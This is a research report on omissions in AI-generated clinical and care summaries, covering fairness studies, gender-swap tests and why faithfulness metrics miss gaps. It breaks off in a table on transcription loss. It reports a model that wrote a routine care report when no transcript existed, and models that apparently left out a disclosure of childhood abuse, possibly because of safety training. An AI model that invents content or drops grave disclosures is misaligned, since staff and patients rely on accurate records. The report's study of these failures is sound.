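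Liu and colleagues tested a simple version of this problem with synthetic speech. GPT-4o, working from Whisper's transcripts, kept all its usual accuracy when a speaker asked a question, changed the subject and then referred back to the question, and 99% when the speaker corrected the question or started again. Models that processed the sound directly kept 82% of their usual accuracy on average across all the types of disruption tested, compared with 95% for GPT-4o with transcripts. Several of them kept only about a fifth when the speaker started again.

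This suggests that digression alone does not necessarily confuse a capable language model working from a good transcript. But in each recording the speaker wanted only one question answered, even if they had started by asking a different one, and the model only had to answer that question. A conversation with someone who has dementia may contain a dozen unfinished subjects, and the summariser must work out which matter.

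A summariser can easily drop contradictions too. Early in the visit Margaret says, "I cook every day." Later she says, "I haven't had the cooker on since Easter." A summary that records only one of these statements will read well but omit a contradiction that might point to memory loss, embarrassment or a wish to stay out of a care home.

A note that says a patient "denies suicidal thoughts" can be accurate but dangerously incomplete if it omits that the patient also mentioned giving away the dog. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) cites research from 2003 in which 78% of patients who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts in their final conversations. The figure covers only people who died, so it doesn't show that most denials are false.

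### When someone else supplies the answer

Relatives often say what the patient has not managed to say, but they can also replace the patient's account with their own. Ruth's remark, "She manages fine, don't you, Mum?" is direct, fits a heading about daily living and makes it easy for the nurse to move on. If Margaret answers, "Well, I manage," the summary will probably describe her as managing and omit her reluctance. It may not even attribute the assessment to Ruth. This is again an inference, because no published test seems to have compared what summaries keep when a relative and a patient disagree.

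*Developing an LLM-based documentation support system with care workers* (Koeszegi, 2026) describes a prototype that wrote notes from 40 recordings of real conversations between care workers and residents in Austrian care homes. Every summary contained something useful, but the summaries also included inaccurate or irrelevant content, and the model sometimes drew incorrect inferences. A summary can contain something useful and still omit most of what a resident said, so the first finding is weak evidence that the summaries were complete.

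Kletter and Koeszegi then used an adapted version in one home for 22 weeks. The care workers wore the recorder on their clothes, so it picked up their voices more clearly than those of the residents, who tended to speak softly. The software often mixed up the speakers. In eight reports the researchers examined closely, an average of 27% of the lines contained information about the care worker, usually mixed with information about the resident. Giving the model some facts about the care worker beforehand reduced such lines from 15 to 10.

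Kletter and Koeszegi did not count omissions, but in a report with only seven points, a line about the care worker's life may displace one about the resident. The two errors may also have the same cause, because if the recorder barely picks up a resident's voice, the model has less of her speech to summarise and more of somebody else's.

On one occasion the computer ran out of memory and produced no transcript, but the model wrote a report anyway. The report mentioned no complaints, no pain and no change in mood. The care worker rated its quality 4 out of 5 and considered 90% of it usable. The model had filled the headings with typical care-note statements, and the same statements could have replaced a resident's actual complaint.

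### What a microphone cannot record

People sometimes answer a question without words. A nurse asks, "Does anyone at home frighten you?" The patient looks at her son and says nothing, and the son offers the nurse some tea. Even a perfect transcript would show only an unanswered question and a remark about tea, without the patient's look at her son.

Lenz and colleagues' results give some idea of how much a transcript leaves out. Nine of the symptoms in their study, such as restlessness and reduced emotional expression, depend on watching the patient. Across the three interviews, GPT-5.1 rated these symptoms "not assessable" in 17 of 27 cases. The clinicians had seen the videos, so "not assessable" was not their most common rating in any of these cases.

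The model's caution also affected other symptoms. Of the symptoms the experts judged present, GPT-5.1 rated five absent and nine "not assessable". The clinicians' most common ratings missed eight, only two of them as "not assessable". A "not assessable" rating on a form shows the reader that something needs checking, but an ordinary summary has no such option, so the symptom may be left out.

Scribes may nevertheless help clinicians notice gestures. In the Dubai simulation, an actor playing a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder picked at her dress, and she said psychiatrists noticed sooner when the scribe freed them from typing. The picking would still reach the note only if the psychiatrist mentioned it aloud or added it afterwards. The psychiatrists approved of the scribe leaving out emotional exchanges, such as a doctor consoling a patient in tears. That may suit a concise note,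 but the crying could matter to the next doctor if it began when the patient mentioned her husband.

Adding a camera can greatly reduce omissions in some settings. For *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026), Menz, Scarfo and colleagues used camera glasses to record ten pharmacists acting out medication histories. A scribe based on Google's Gemini omitted 358 of 2,160 details when it processed only the sound from 100 recordings, and 10 when it also had the video.

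Most of the lost information was on the packaging. Errors about a medicine's strength and form made up 267 of the 410 errors in the sound-only notes, and accuracy on those details rose from 28% to 97% with video. Accuracy about why the patient took the medicine was 99% either way, since people said that aloud. Menz and colleagues had refined their instructions using video, so better instructions might have improved the sound-only notes, but no instruction could recover a dose that nobody read out. The study shows that video can help a scribe record what is printed on a box of tablets, but whether it would help one record a frightened glance remains untested.

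### The risk of inferring too much

A summariser told to look for hidden meanings will also record things people did not mean. Margaret may avoid the stairs only because her bed is now on the ground floor. If the summariser writes "afraid of falling, mobility declining", someone may use the note to argue that she should no longer live at home.

Reading too much into a remark was one of the main errors in Arai and Ren's test. In one scenario, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People understood this as an offer of help, but a model took it to mean "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." Instructions to interpret people charitably, avoid unsupported conclusions or reason through the context raised the smallest GPT-5 model's accuracy on the full set from 41% to as much as 73%. They made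 little difference to larger models.

Summaries contain the same kind of error. One of Gülegen and colleagues' simulated patients expressed passive wishes to be dead, and the interviewer recorded that he had no suicidal thoughts or plans. The AI report said, "Suicidality is present." It also said he had hallucinations, which the interviewer's report did not. In Dubai, a psychiatrist saw a note that wrongly described a patient's mood as "euphoric". Another psychiatrist had asked a patient about hearing voices and was pleased that the scribe wrote "denied auditory hallucinations". Bokhari and colleagues warn that such translations can suggest a more specific assessment than took place.

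Telling the summariser to infer more would not necessarily reduce omissions. Gülegen and colleagues' AI reports left out much of what patients had said, but they also contained an average of 13.2 unsupported items, compared with 7.0 in the human reports. The study used six interviews, so this difference could be due to chance.

Developers who screen conversations for suicide risk face the same difficulty. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes a model that checks conversations with an AI therapist. Its instructions state that people may use indirect language and may be in real danger even when they deny or minimise it, but also that false alarms are "deeply harmful". A clinical note needs a similar balance, but it can also quote the person, which a yes-or-no risk flag cannot.

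For Margaret, the note could say, "Says she doesn't 'bother with the stairs now'. Reason not asked." This keeps the hint without turning it into a diagnosis and gives the next nurse a question to ask. The summariser would still have to identify which remarks to quote, since quoting every odd phrase could make the note almost as long as the transcript.

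## Fairness research on whose words a summary keeps

A summariser might drop Margaret's remark about the bathroom floor because of how she worded it. It might also keep less of what some people say because of who they are, when they speak or how little they say. Researchers have tested this second possibility mostly on tweets, reviews, debates and case notes, and seldom on the kind of conversation an AI scribe records.

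### Two definitions of a fair summary

Most of these studies define fairness in one of two ways. Under proportional representation, each person or group gets the same share of the summary as they had of the source. Under equal representation, each person or group gets an equal share, however much they said.

Suppose the nurse, Ruth and Margaret say 1,000 words between them, and the summary has 90 words:

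| Speaker | Words spoken | Summary words, proportional | Summary words, equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 500 | 45 | 30 |
| Ruth | 400 | 36 | 30 |
| Margaret | 100 | 9 | 30 |

A summary can meet either definition without mentioning the fall. The line "Enjoys her tea and is pleased with the tablets" has the nine words Margaret is due under the proportional definition. Mentioning her garden and her grandson could extend it to the 30 words needed to meet the equal definition.

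A summary can also count as unfair even if it records the fall. "Possible fall at night, on floor until morning" takes eight words. Researchers often tolerate a shortfall of up to a fifth, so eight words would pass the proportional test, but the equal test would require at least 24. Those eight words would help the next nurse much more than 30 about tea and the garden.

Equal representation at least leaves more room for the fall. Proportional representation disadvantages people who find speaking difficult, because it bases the attention they should get on how much they managed to say. If aphasia limits a patient to a tenth of the talk, a summary that gives her a tenth of its words counts as fair under this standard.

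### Tweets, reviews and court hearings

*Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (Dash, Shandilya and colleagues, 2018) applied both definitions to eight programs that summarised tweets by selecting some of them. One collection contained 4,037 tweets about the allergy drug Claritin, 62% of them by women. One program, SumBasic, selected 27 tweets by women and 23 by men. Its summary under-represented women by the proportional definition and men by the equal definition. Neither result shows whether the summary mentioned heart palpitations and shortness of breath, which women had reported and men had not.

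Researchers then studied dialect. In *Dialect Diversity in Text Summarization on Twitter*, Keswani and Celis (2020) tested seven summarization programs on tweets in African-American English and in white Americans' English. Most programs selected too few African-American English tweets, even when these made up half the collection. The researchers suspect this was due to the programs' scoring rules, some of which favoured tweets with frequently used words. Language models don't choose sentences by such rules, so the explanation may not apply to AI scribes.

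In *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (2023), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested language models on PerspectiveSumm, a benchmark that includes transcripts of US Supreme Court hearings. They treated each speaker in the hearings as a group and counted a summary as unfair if any speaker's share of it fell below 80% of their share of the source. About 97% of GPT-4's Supreme Court summaries were unfair by this standard, but the average shortfall per speaker was only 4.6 percentage points.

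Both figures are hard to interpret. A summary fails the first test if even one of up to ten speakers is slightly underrepresented. The average has the opposite weakness, because it can hide a complete omission. If a summary ignores one of ten speakers, and that person spoke 2% of the words, the average shortfall rises by only 0.2 points. The average would therefore barely change if a summary left out a patient who said only one thing, even if it was important.

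Zhang and colleagues also found that summaries written by people were often unfair. When the researchers used shared words to trace a summary's content back to its source, 95% of the human summaries of Amazon reviews were unfair, compared with 68% of GPT-3.5's. When they used BARTScore, which compares meaning using a language model, the figures were 92% and 93%, so GPT-3.5's apparent advantage depended on the tracing method.

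Comparing shares also doesn't account for repetition. If five reviewers praise a hotel's view, a good summary includes that point once. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed Equal Coverage, a measure that compares how many of the summary's sentences each group's documents support.

This works for reviews but could penalise a good care note. Suppose Margaret and Ruth both say that the tablets are helping and that Margaret is eating well. A two-sentence summary of those facts would score as perfectly even, because each woman's words support both sentences. Adding a sentence about the fall, which only Margaret mentioned, would make the score worse. The score is calculated from the sentences in the summary, so a fact missing from all of them has no effect on it.

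Their second measure, Coverage Parity, is more useful here because it shows whether a group repeatedly gets too much or too little attention across many summaries. A scribe that underrepresents a different person at each visit may have the same average score per summary as one that always underrepresents the patient, but only the second has a consistent bias. Most of the 13 language models that Li, Zhang and colleagues tested consistently favoured some groups. Larger models are not reliably fairer. In *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), a study of news summaries, the largest version of Qwen2.5 kept to the source's proportions less closely than a version with about a twentieth as many parameters.

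### When a person speaks

The order of the source texts can affect a summary as much as who wrote them. In *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization*, Olabisi and Agrawal (2024) had seven models summarise sets of 90 tweets, 30 from each of three dialect groups. When one group's tweets came first, the summaries on average resembled that group's tweets most. Shuffling the tweets largely removed the difference. Order made almost no difference to the summaries by Claude 3 Opus, the newest of the seven models. Shuffling would not work for a conversation, because an answer makes sense only after its question.

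*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) studied speaking order in real debates. Five models summarised 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. For each speaker, another model extracted everything the summary attributed to that person, and software compared the extract with the original speech. Three people who checked 30 of these extracts judged 96% of them accurate.

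This method separates inclusion bias, in which summaries leave out more of what some people said than others, from hallucination bias, in which they attribute more invented or distorted statements to some people than to others. It also detects omissions that a single score for the whole summary can miss. The researchers invented a three-person debate about buying doughnuts and scored several summaries of it. A summary that ignored one speaker scored 0.71 on a standard similarity measure, while a legitimate paraphrase covering all three scored 0.62. The paraphrase scored higher, 0.56 to 0.51, when the researchers scored the summaries speaker by speaker.

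The published regression results imply the following average scores for speakers at different points in a debate. Each score compares a few summary sentences with a whole speech, so even a good summary scores well below 1.

| Model | First speaker | Middle of the debate | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
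| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Four of the five models represented speakers in the middle worst, and Phi-4 and Gemma 3 left many of them out completely. The content of the speeches can't fully explain the differences in coverage, because the Claude models favoured early speakers and the two small models favoured late ones in the same debates. Opening speakers may still have said more that was worth summarising.

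Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not reduce the bias, and it lowered GPT-5's scores. Summarising each speech separately, grouping the results by theme and then combining them worked better. With Claude Sonnet 4, this method raised the score for the middle of a debate from 0.17 to 0.26, though it lowered the first speaker's from 0.46 to 0.38. QUIXXS, the psychiatric scribe, also works in stages, condensing an interview five minutes at a time, but it may not get the same benefit. Cunningham and colleagues divided debates into complete speeches, and they cite earlier work in which a staged approach made most kinds of summary worse.

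Speakers of less widely used languages also fared worse, even when the models worked from official English translations. Some of the loss may have happened in translation. The Claude models included more of what left-of-centre politicians said. These comparisons involve different people making different speeches, so they are weaker evidence about the summariser than a test that keeps the words the same.

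Margaret mentioned the bathroom in the middle of the visit, so a similar position bias could be part of why the summary left it out. But a debate with about 25 prepared speeches is very different from a short visit in which three people take turns, and the size of any effect in such a visit is unknown.

### Life stories

*Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026) used more personal material, transcripts of interviews in which 154 Black and white Americans described the main chapters of their lives. Three small open models, two versions of Llama and one of Qwen, summarised each account five times.

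The differences between groups varied by model. With the smaller Llama model, summaries of white men's accounts were closer in meaning to the originals than summaries of Black men's and women's accounts. With the larger Llama model, summaries of white men's accounts were closer than those of white women's. With Qwen, summaries of Black men's accounts were the least close. Many of the differences in the study were small.

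The researchers measured how well the content of each summary matched the interview, not how much of the interview it covered. A summary that left out a death in the family could still score well, so none of these figures is an omission rate.

The clearest evidence of omissions comes from three psychology researchers who read eight of the interviews in full. They repeatedly found that the models skipped or played down grave events. Summaries of one interview consistently left out a brother's death. Another summary did not mention that a woman had spoken at length about being sexually abused as a child. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made the models avoid the subject. If so, an AI scribe in social work could leave out disclosures of abuse, which are among the most important things to record.

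The psychologists also answered questions about completeness and significant omissions, but Subbiah and colleagues had to discard the answers. The psychologists had mistakenly thought the summaries covered the entire interview, when they covered only the part about life chapters. Even with usable answers, eight interviews would have been too few to show whether the models omitted more for one group than another.

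Different people told different stories, so a gap between groups could come from the stories or from the model. Subbiah and colleagues partly addressed this by summarising each transcript again after telling the model the speaker's race and gender. All three models then listed self-awareness or personal growth less often among Black men's values. The transcripts had not changed, so the added label was the likely cause.

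### The same care record with the gender swapped

In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) swapped gender in records of older people much like Margaret. Social workers at a London local authority had written the records, which described people's care needs in 200 to 500 words. Rickman used a language model to make a second version of each, changing "Mrs Smith" to "Mr Smith" or the reverse, along with the pronouns. A program then rejected any pair whose sentences differed in length, not counting gendered words. Rickman also excluded records that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific conditions, because a swap could change their meaning.

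This left 617 pairs. Four models summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs of summaries. The London School of Economics, where Rickman works, mistakenly reports the total as 29,616 pairs in *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care*.

Comparing summaries of real men and women would have mixed the summariser's effect with differences in their care needs and in how social workers described them. In a swapped pair, the needs and the description are the same, so a consistent difference between the summaries must come from how the summariser responds to gender. The method needs many pairs because a model may summarise the same text differently each time. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* points out that a swap can show that the changed attribute caused a difference, but not why.

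Google's Gemma used more health-related words for men, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any measure:

| Words about | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |

The two older models, BART and T5, showed some differences in wording and content.

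Gemma's average gap was modest, at about one extra physical health word in every five or six summaries of men, but some individual differences were serious. One man's summary mentioned a "serious fall and fractured bone" in his neck. When the same record was about a woman, the summary referred only to her "current situation and her healthcare needs". In another pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's referred to "health complications".

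Many of these losses came from summaries that described the document instead of the person. Gemma used the word "text" 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men, often in openings such as "The text describes". Such a sentence can mention a topic, such as medical history, without giving any facts about it.

The gap could also have arisen if Gemma's summaries for men included illnesses that weren't in the men's records, so Rickman checked whether 54 medical terms appeared in summaries but not in the records. Rickman found only 18 cases across the four models, 11 of them in women's summaries. This is good evidence that the gap came mainly from omissions.

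Word counts measure omissions imperfectly, because a summary can keep a fact in different words or use a health word while leaving out the important detail. The test behind the totals in the table also treats every word as independent, but six summaries of one record will tend to repeat the same words, which could make the gap look more certain than it is. However, Rickman's analysis of individual words allowed for differences between records, and about 400 artificial case notes produced a similar pattern.

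*Sex and gender in digital mental health* (2026) fairly concludes from the contrast with Llama 3 that the bias is not inherent to the technology. It also says that Gemma recast women's health problems as emotional ones, but in Rickman's word counts, BART was the model that used "emotional" significantly more for women, and it used "anxious" far more for men.

The Gemma and Llama 3 models Rickman tested are small and date from 2024, so neither result shows how a current scribe would behave. LSE says it is also unclear which models councils use. A buyer would have to run the test on the product itself and repeat it whenever the vendor changed the underlying model.

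### From identity to manner of speaking

Rickman's results show that a summariser can omit a health problem because of a detail that should make no difference, but not how often one would omit Margaret's fall. In the record of the broken neck, a social worker had already understood what happened and written it down plainly. Nobody has done that for Margaret when a scribe processes her visit, and her words may not reach the summariser intact.

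These studies also mostly define groups by identity, such as gender, race or political party. Dialect and language are partly ways of speaking, but the dialect studies used tweets and the parliamentary study used an official record of speeches. The life stories are the closest to ordinary talk, but that study did not compare people with and without dementia, aphasia or any other condition that affects speech.

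A person's manner of speaking is harder to swap than their gender. Changing "Mrs" to "Mr" leaves every fact in place, but replacing "I fell in the bathroom" with "the floor came up to meet me" makes it less certain that the speaker fell. For the comparison to be fair, researchers have to show that listeners would take the same fact from both versions. Matched-speaker tests use the same idea by having different people convey the same facts.

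Researchers could isolate the effect of a diagnosis more simply by giving a summariser the same transcript twice, once with a note that the patient has dementia and once without. If the summary produced with the note left out more of what she said, the diagnosis would be the cause, since the transcripts would be identical. Some differences could be fair. For example, a summary might include more detail about a fall because someone with dementia may need more follow-up. But if the summary mentioned the fall only when the note was absent, she could miss follow-up she needs because of the diagnosis.

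## Faithfulness metrics and what they cannot see

To compare how much summaries omit of what different speakers say, we need a score that falls when a summary leaves out a fact. Many standard scores don't, because they measure only faithfulness, the degree to which the source supports what the summary says. A summary that omits Margaret's night on the bathroom floor can still be perfectly faithful.

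### Two directions of checking

Faithfulness is a form of precision, and completeness is a form of recall:

Faithfulness = supported summary claims / all summary claims

Completeness = source facts captured / source facts that matter

A faithfulness check goes from the summary to the source, and a completeness check goes from the source to the summary.

Suppose Margaret's visit established ten facts that her care plan needs. Nine are routine, such as her better sleep, her good appetite and her new tablets, and the tenth is her probable fall. One summary correctly records only the nine routine facts. All nine claims are supported, so its faithfulness is 100%, but its completeness is 90%. Another summary records all ten facts but adds that Ruth lives nearby, which nobody mentioned. Its completeness is 100%, but its faithfulness is 10/11, or 91%. A buyer who compared faithfulness scores would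 choose the summary that omits the fall.

Completeness also has a weakness, because the score would still be 90% if the summary omitted Margaret's appetite instead of the fall. Weighting facts by importance, as MED-OMIT does, would give the two omissions different scores. If the fall counted for ten points and each routine fact for one, omitting the fall would cut completeness to 9/19, or 47%.

A fact can also be present but wrong. *An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics for Automated Medical Note Generation* (Ben Abacha, Michalopoulos and colleagues, 2023) therefore counts incorrect facts separately from omitted ones. If low back pain that "started 8 years ago" becomes back pain that "stopped 8 days ago", the note has neither captured the fact nor omitted it. The paper's omission rate is the number of omitted facts divided by the number of facts in a reference note, so it can be lower than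 100% minus completeness.

Automated checkers sometimes mistake omissions for unsupported content. Fox and colleagues cite a test by Britain's medicines regulator in which a language model made this mistake with radiology reports, while radiologists distinguished the two.

### What each kind of metric compares

ROUGE is a family of metrics that measure how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, usually written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that both summaries contain in the same order, allowing gaps. The recall version divides the overlap by the length of the reference, so omitting a fact lowers the score if the reference includes it. The precision version divides the overlap by the length of the summary, so an omission may raise the score.

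Ben Abacha and colleagues compared scores from 21 metrics with errors that medically trained annotators had marked. In one dataset, ROUGE-1 recall correlated with the omission rate at −0.84, and ROUGE-1 precision at −0.46. The best metric varied between datasets, so a hospital can't assume that a metric that worked well on one of them will work for its own notes.

Even the recall version counts matching words rather than matching facts. If the reference is "possible fall in bathroom at night" and the summary is "no problems in bathroom at night", four of the reference's six words match, even though the summary omits the possible fall.

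Embedding metrics such as BERTScore are designed to compare meaning. They represent each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. To calculate recall, BERTScore matches each word in the reference with the most similar word in the summary and averages the similarities. An omission can lower this score, but often not by much, because every reference word is matched with something in the summary. If the reference mentions a fall and the summary doesn't, "fall" might be matched with "unsteady" or "tablets" and still add to the score.

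Long notes can also be a problem. Models of the kind behind BERTScore typically process up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 31% of the summaries in Ben Abacha and colleagues' largest collection were longer. Unless the software processes a long note in sections, the score can't reflect a fact missing from the part beyond the limit. More complex metrics aren't always better, either. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation*, Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues (2022) found that counting the character changes needed to turn one note into another matched clinicians' judgements at least as well as BERTScore.

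Entailment metrics use a model to judge whether one text implies another. They usually test whether the source implies each sentence of the summary. An omission can't lower that score, because a missing fact leaves no sentence to test. If the metric instead tests whether the summary implies a particular source fact, omitting that fact lowers the score.

The reversed test is still unreliable. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tried it on 80 matched pairs of meeting summaries. In each pair, one summary included a chosen fact and the other omitted it. The best entailment checker scored 0.640, while guessing would score 0.5. The score is the probability that a checker rates a random summary with an omission as more suspect than a random one without.

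Their own method changes the source instead. In one example, they replaced "nearly three quarters" of primary schools with "nearly two thirds" and left the summary alone. A language model then calculated how likely the summary was, given each version of the source:

Effect = average log-probability per token with the original source − the same average with the altered source

Changing the fraction in the source should make the summary less likely if the summary mentions the fraction, and should have less effect if it doesn't. Averaging over several replacements gave scores of 0.764 to 0.825, depending on the model. But rewording the source without changing its meaning also affected the result, and a single-replacement version that subtracted this effect scored only 0.591 to 0.624. The method therefore depends heavily on wording, which is a drawback for a speaker like Margaret, whose words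 a good summary would have to translate. It also requires someone to choose which fact to test.

Question-answering metrics usually generate questions from the summary and check whether the source gives the same answers. A summary that mentions only sleep and appetite will produce questions about sleep and appetite, so omitting the fall does not affect the score. Questions generated from the source could expose the omission, but only if the software selected the fall as something to ask about. Metrics built for news articles may also work poorly on other kinds of text. Ben Abacha and colleagues tried one entailment metric and one question-answering metric of this kind on clinical notes, and neither did well.

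Other methods split the summary into single claims and check each one. This is more precise than checking whole sentences, because "sleeping better since starting new tablets" makes at least two claims. But an omission still can't lower the score if the method splits only the summary. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) criticises early methods of this kind for neglecting recall. To measure completeness, a method also has to list the source's facts and look for them in the summary. Researchers now often give this task to an LLM judge.

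### Asking people to rate the note

Many studies of AI scribes use some version of the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9). Raters score a note from 1 to 5 on whether it is up-to-date, accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct, synthesised and internally consistent. A thorough note covers every issue important to the patient, so an omission should lower that score, but it may have little effect on the total. A note that scored 1 for thoroughness and 5 for everything else would get 41 out of 45.

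The scale doesn't list what a note should contain. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, a study of clinics for US veterans, added 18 specific items, including the medication list and psychosocial concerns. Raters are less likely to overlook a gap when they check for named content than when they give a general impression.

Raters also need something to compare the note with. In *The 9-Item Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9) score is not useful*, Walker, Wang and colleagues (2017) had pairs of emergency staff rate notes that doctors had written alone or with a human scribe. The raters saw only the notes. The paired raters' total scores were almost uncorrelated (0.07), and in one case one rater gave a note 18 points and the other gave it 41.

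The raters agreed on whether a note contained an error or omission only 55% of the time. They reported omissions in about 42% of cases, and two people answering at random at that rate would agree about 51% of the time. Training might have helped, since these raters had none. They also spent only about three minutes on each note, whereas the scale's developers, who reported much better agreement, had allowed seven to ten minutes and access to the patient's full history.

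Using language models as raters doesn't solve the problem of the missing source. In *AI-Assisted Medical Documentation in a Multilingual Swiss Health Care System*, three models rated thoroughness without a reference to check against. The researchers acknowledge that such ratings reflect how plausible a note seems, not whether it is correct.

Letting raters hear the conversation helps in principle, but they may still disagree. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* (Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), seven junior doctors listened to recordings of 31 calls about suspected heart attacks and rated AI summaries of them. Two doctors rated each summary, and their average agreement was 0.19, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the five summaries with the lowest agreement, thoroughness was among the qualities raters disagreed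 about most. One doctor, who rated all five, commented most often on missing information, mistakes about timing and unsupported inferences.

A scale can also produce high scores while barely distinguishing one note from another. *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a scribe made by the company that employs some of the researchers. Two raters heard each consultation, and 99% of all ratings were 4 or 5. On thoroughness, the raters were never more than one point apart, but their agreement beyond chance was only 0.35. Khan and colleagues reasonably point out that such coefficients are low when almost every score is high. The ratings show that the raters liked the notes, but they are weak evidence of which notes left something out.

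A different agreement statistic can make similar ratings look much better. Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, used a statistic that compares the spread of the raters' scores with the spread of random scores, and treated values above 0.7 as high. If one rater gave every note a 4 and the other gave every note a 5, the statistic would be 0.75, even though the raters never agreed on a score or distinguished one note from another.

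### Counting omissions against a reference summary

Zou and colleagues created OLDS, a dataset that labels omissions in summaries of everyday chats, emails, meetings and customer service exchanges. They first posted it in 2022. A program labels each machine-written summary in three steps:

1. It finds the lines of dialogue that best match the reference summary, using ROUGE, and does the same for the machine's summary.
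2. It marks a line as omitted if it matches only the reference. It also marks a line that matches both if the line shares a word with the reference that the machine's summary lacks.
3. If several marked lines lack the same words, it keeps only the earliest.

In one chat, Karen says she has a friend who is a psychologist. The reference summary includes the friend's profession, but the machine's summary includes only Karen's plan to call her friend for advice. The program marks Karen's line as an omission because "psychologist" is missing. People who checked samples of the labels accepted about 95% of them.

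The omission rate for a summary is then:

Omission rate = reference words missing from the machine's summary / all reference words found in the matching dialogue

The program counts the words line by line, ignores very common ones and treats forms such as "sleep" and "sleeping" as the same.

This measure works badly for indirect speech. Suppose the reference for Margaret's visit reads, "Possible fall in bathroom. Sleeping better on new tablets, eating well." The machine's summary has only the second sentence. Ruth's remark shares six counted words with the reference, and the summary keeps them all. Margaret's remark that the bathroom floor "came up to meet me" shares only "bathroom". The omission rate is therefore at most 1/7 (14%). "Fall" doesn't count because nobody said it. If the machine had added "Bathroom clean", the rate would be zero, even though the summary would still omit the possible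 fall.

Zou and colleagues found that at least 70% of summaries omitted something, even when the models had extensive prior training, and almost 90% did for meetings and customer service. The omitted lines came from all parts of the conversations. These results are dated, because the models were BART, T5 and others of that generation. The percentages count summaries with at least one omission and don't measure the share of facts lost.

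The omission rate correlated with ROUGE-1 at −0.41 to −0.57, depending on the type of conversation. Some correlation was inevitable because the omission labels came from ROUGE and word matching.

### Faithfulness and completeness in newer models

For Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, 28 language models each summarised the same 1,800 conversations. The researchers checked in both directions, looking for key facts in each summary and for support for each of its claims in the transcript. Faithfulness averaged between 91.0% and 96.4%, depending on the model, while completeness ranged from 42.2% to 81.7%. Four of the models show how little faithfulness reveals about completeness:

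| Model | Healthcare, faithful | Healthcare, complete | Meetings, faithful | Meetings, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.5% | 91.2% | 98.2% | 80.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5% | 80.2% | 97.7% | 61.6% |
| GPT-4o | 96.5% | 73.7% | 97.6% | 36.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.4% | 60.8% | 97.3% | 27.6% |

On healthcare conversations, the four models were almost equally faithful, but GPT-4o-mini left out more than four times as many key facts as GPT-5. Each conversation had about 21 key facts, of which GPT-5 omitted roughly two.

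Zhou and colleagues told the models only to summarise the conversation. A scribe's detailed instructions could raise or lower completeness, and newer models may do better than GPT-5. The study's healthcare material came from public research collections, including two that Fox and colleagues used to audit scribes, so it provides little evidence about patients with dementia or impaired speech.

The list of key facts could also be incomplete. Gemini 3 Pro drew it up from the transcripts, then reviewed its own choices. People checked only the facts it had listed and then rejected, and restored about a third of them. If Gemini had classed Margaret's remark as small talk and never listed it, every summary could have left out the fall without scoring any lower.

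### When the answer key has the same gap

Notes written by clinicians also leave things out, so they are an imperfect reference for judging summaries. Moramarco and colleagues had five GPs listen to 57 mock consultations and assess five notes on each. One note was by the doctor who had held the consultation, though the GPs didn't know this. The GPs found an average of 3.9 omissions in the doctors' notes and 6.6 in the machine-written ones.

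Not all of those 3.9 omissions were clear failures. Agreement on the number of omissions was only 0.374, well below the 0.667 often treated as the minimum, partly because some GPs wanted thorough notes and others only the essentials. A later audit by Fox and colleagues found that reference notes also left out facts, and AI notes sometimes score higher for thoroughness than human ones. In a study from the scribe company Suki, Palm and colleagues asked specialists to write "gold" notes from recordings. Raters gave these notes 3.80 out of 5 for thoroughness and Suki's notes 4.22. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes and reported scores of 3.94 for clinicians' notes and 4.56 for AI notes.

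If the reference omits a fact, a worse summary can score higher. Suppose the reference is a clinician's note on Margaret's visit that lists nine routine facts but omits her fall. An AI summary with the same nine facts gets 100% for both recall and precision. A summary that also records the fall gets the same recall, but its precision drops to 90% because the fall isn't in the note.

A transcript used as the answer key hides whatever speech recognition lost, which is especially misleading when comparing speakers. Suppose two patients each convey 20 important facts, and the software transcribes one of them less well:

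| | Clearly transcribed patient | Poorly transcribed patient |
|---|---|---|
| Facts the patient conveyed | 20 | 20 |
| Facts in the transcript | 20 | 15 |
| Facts in the summary | 16 | 12 |
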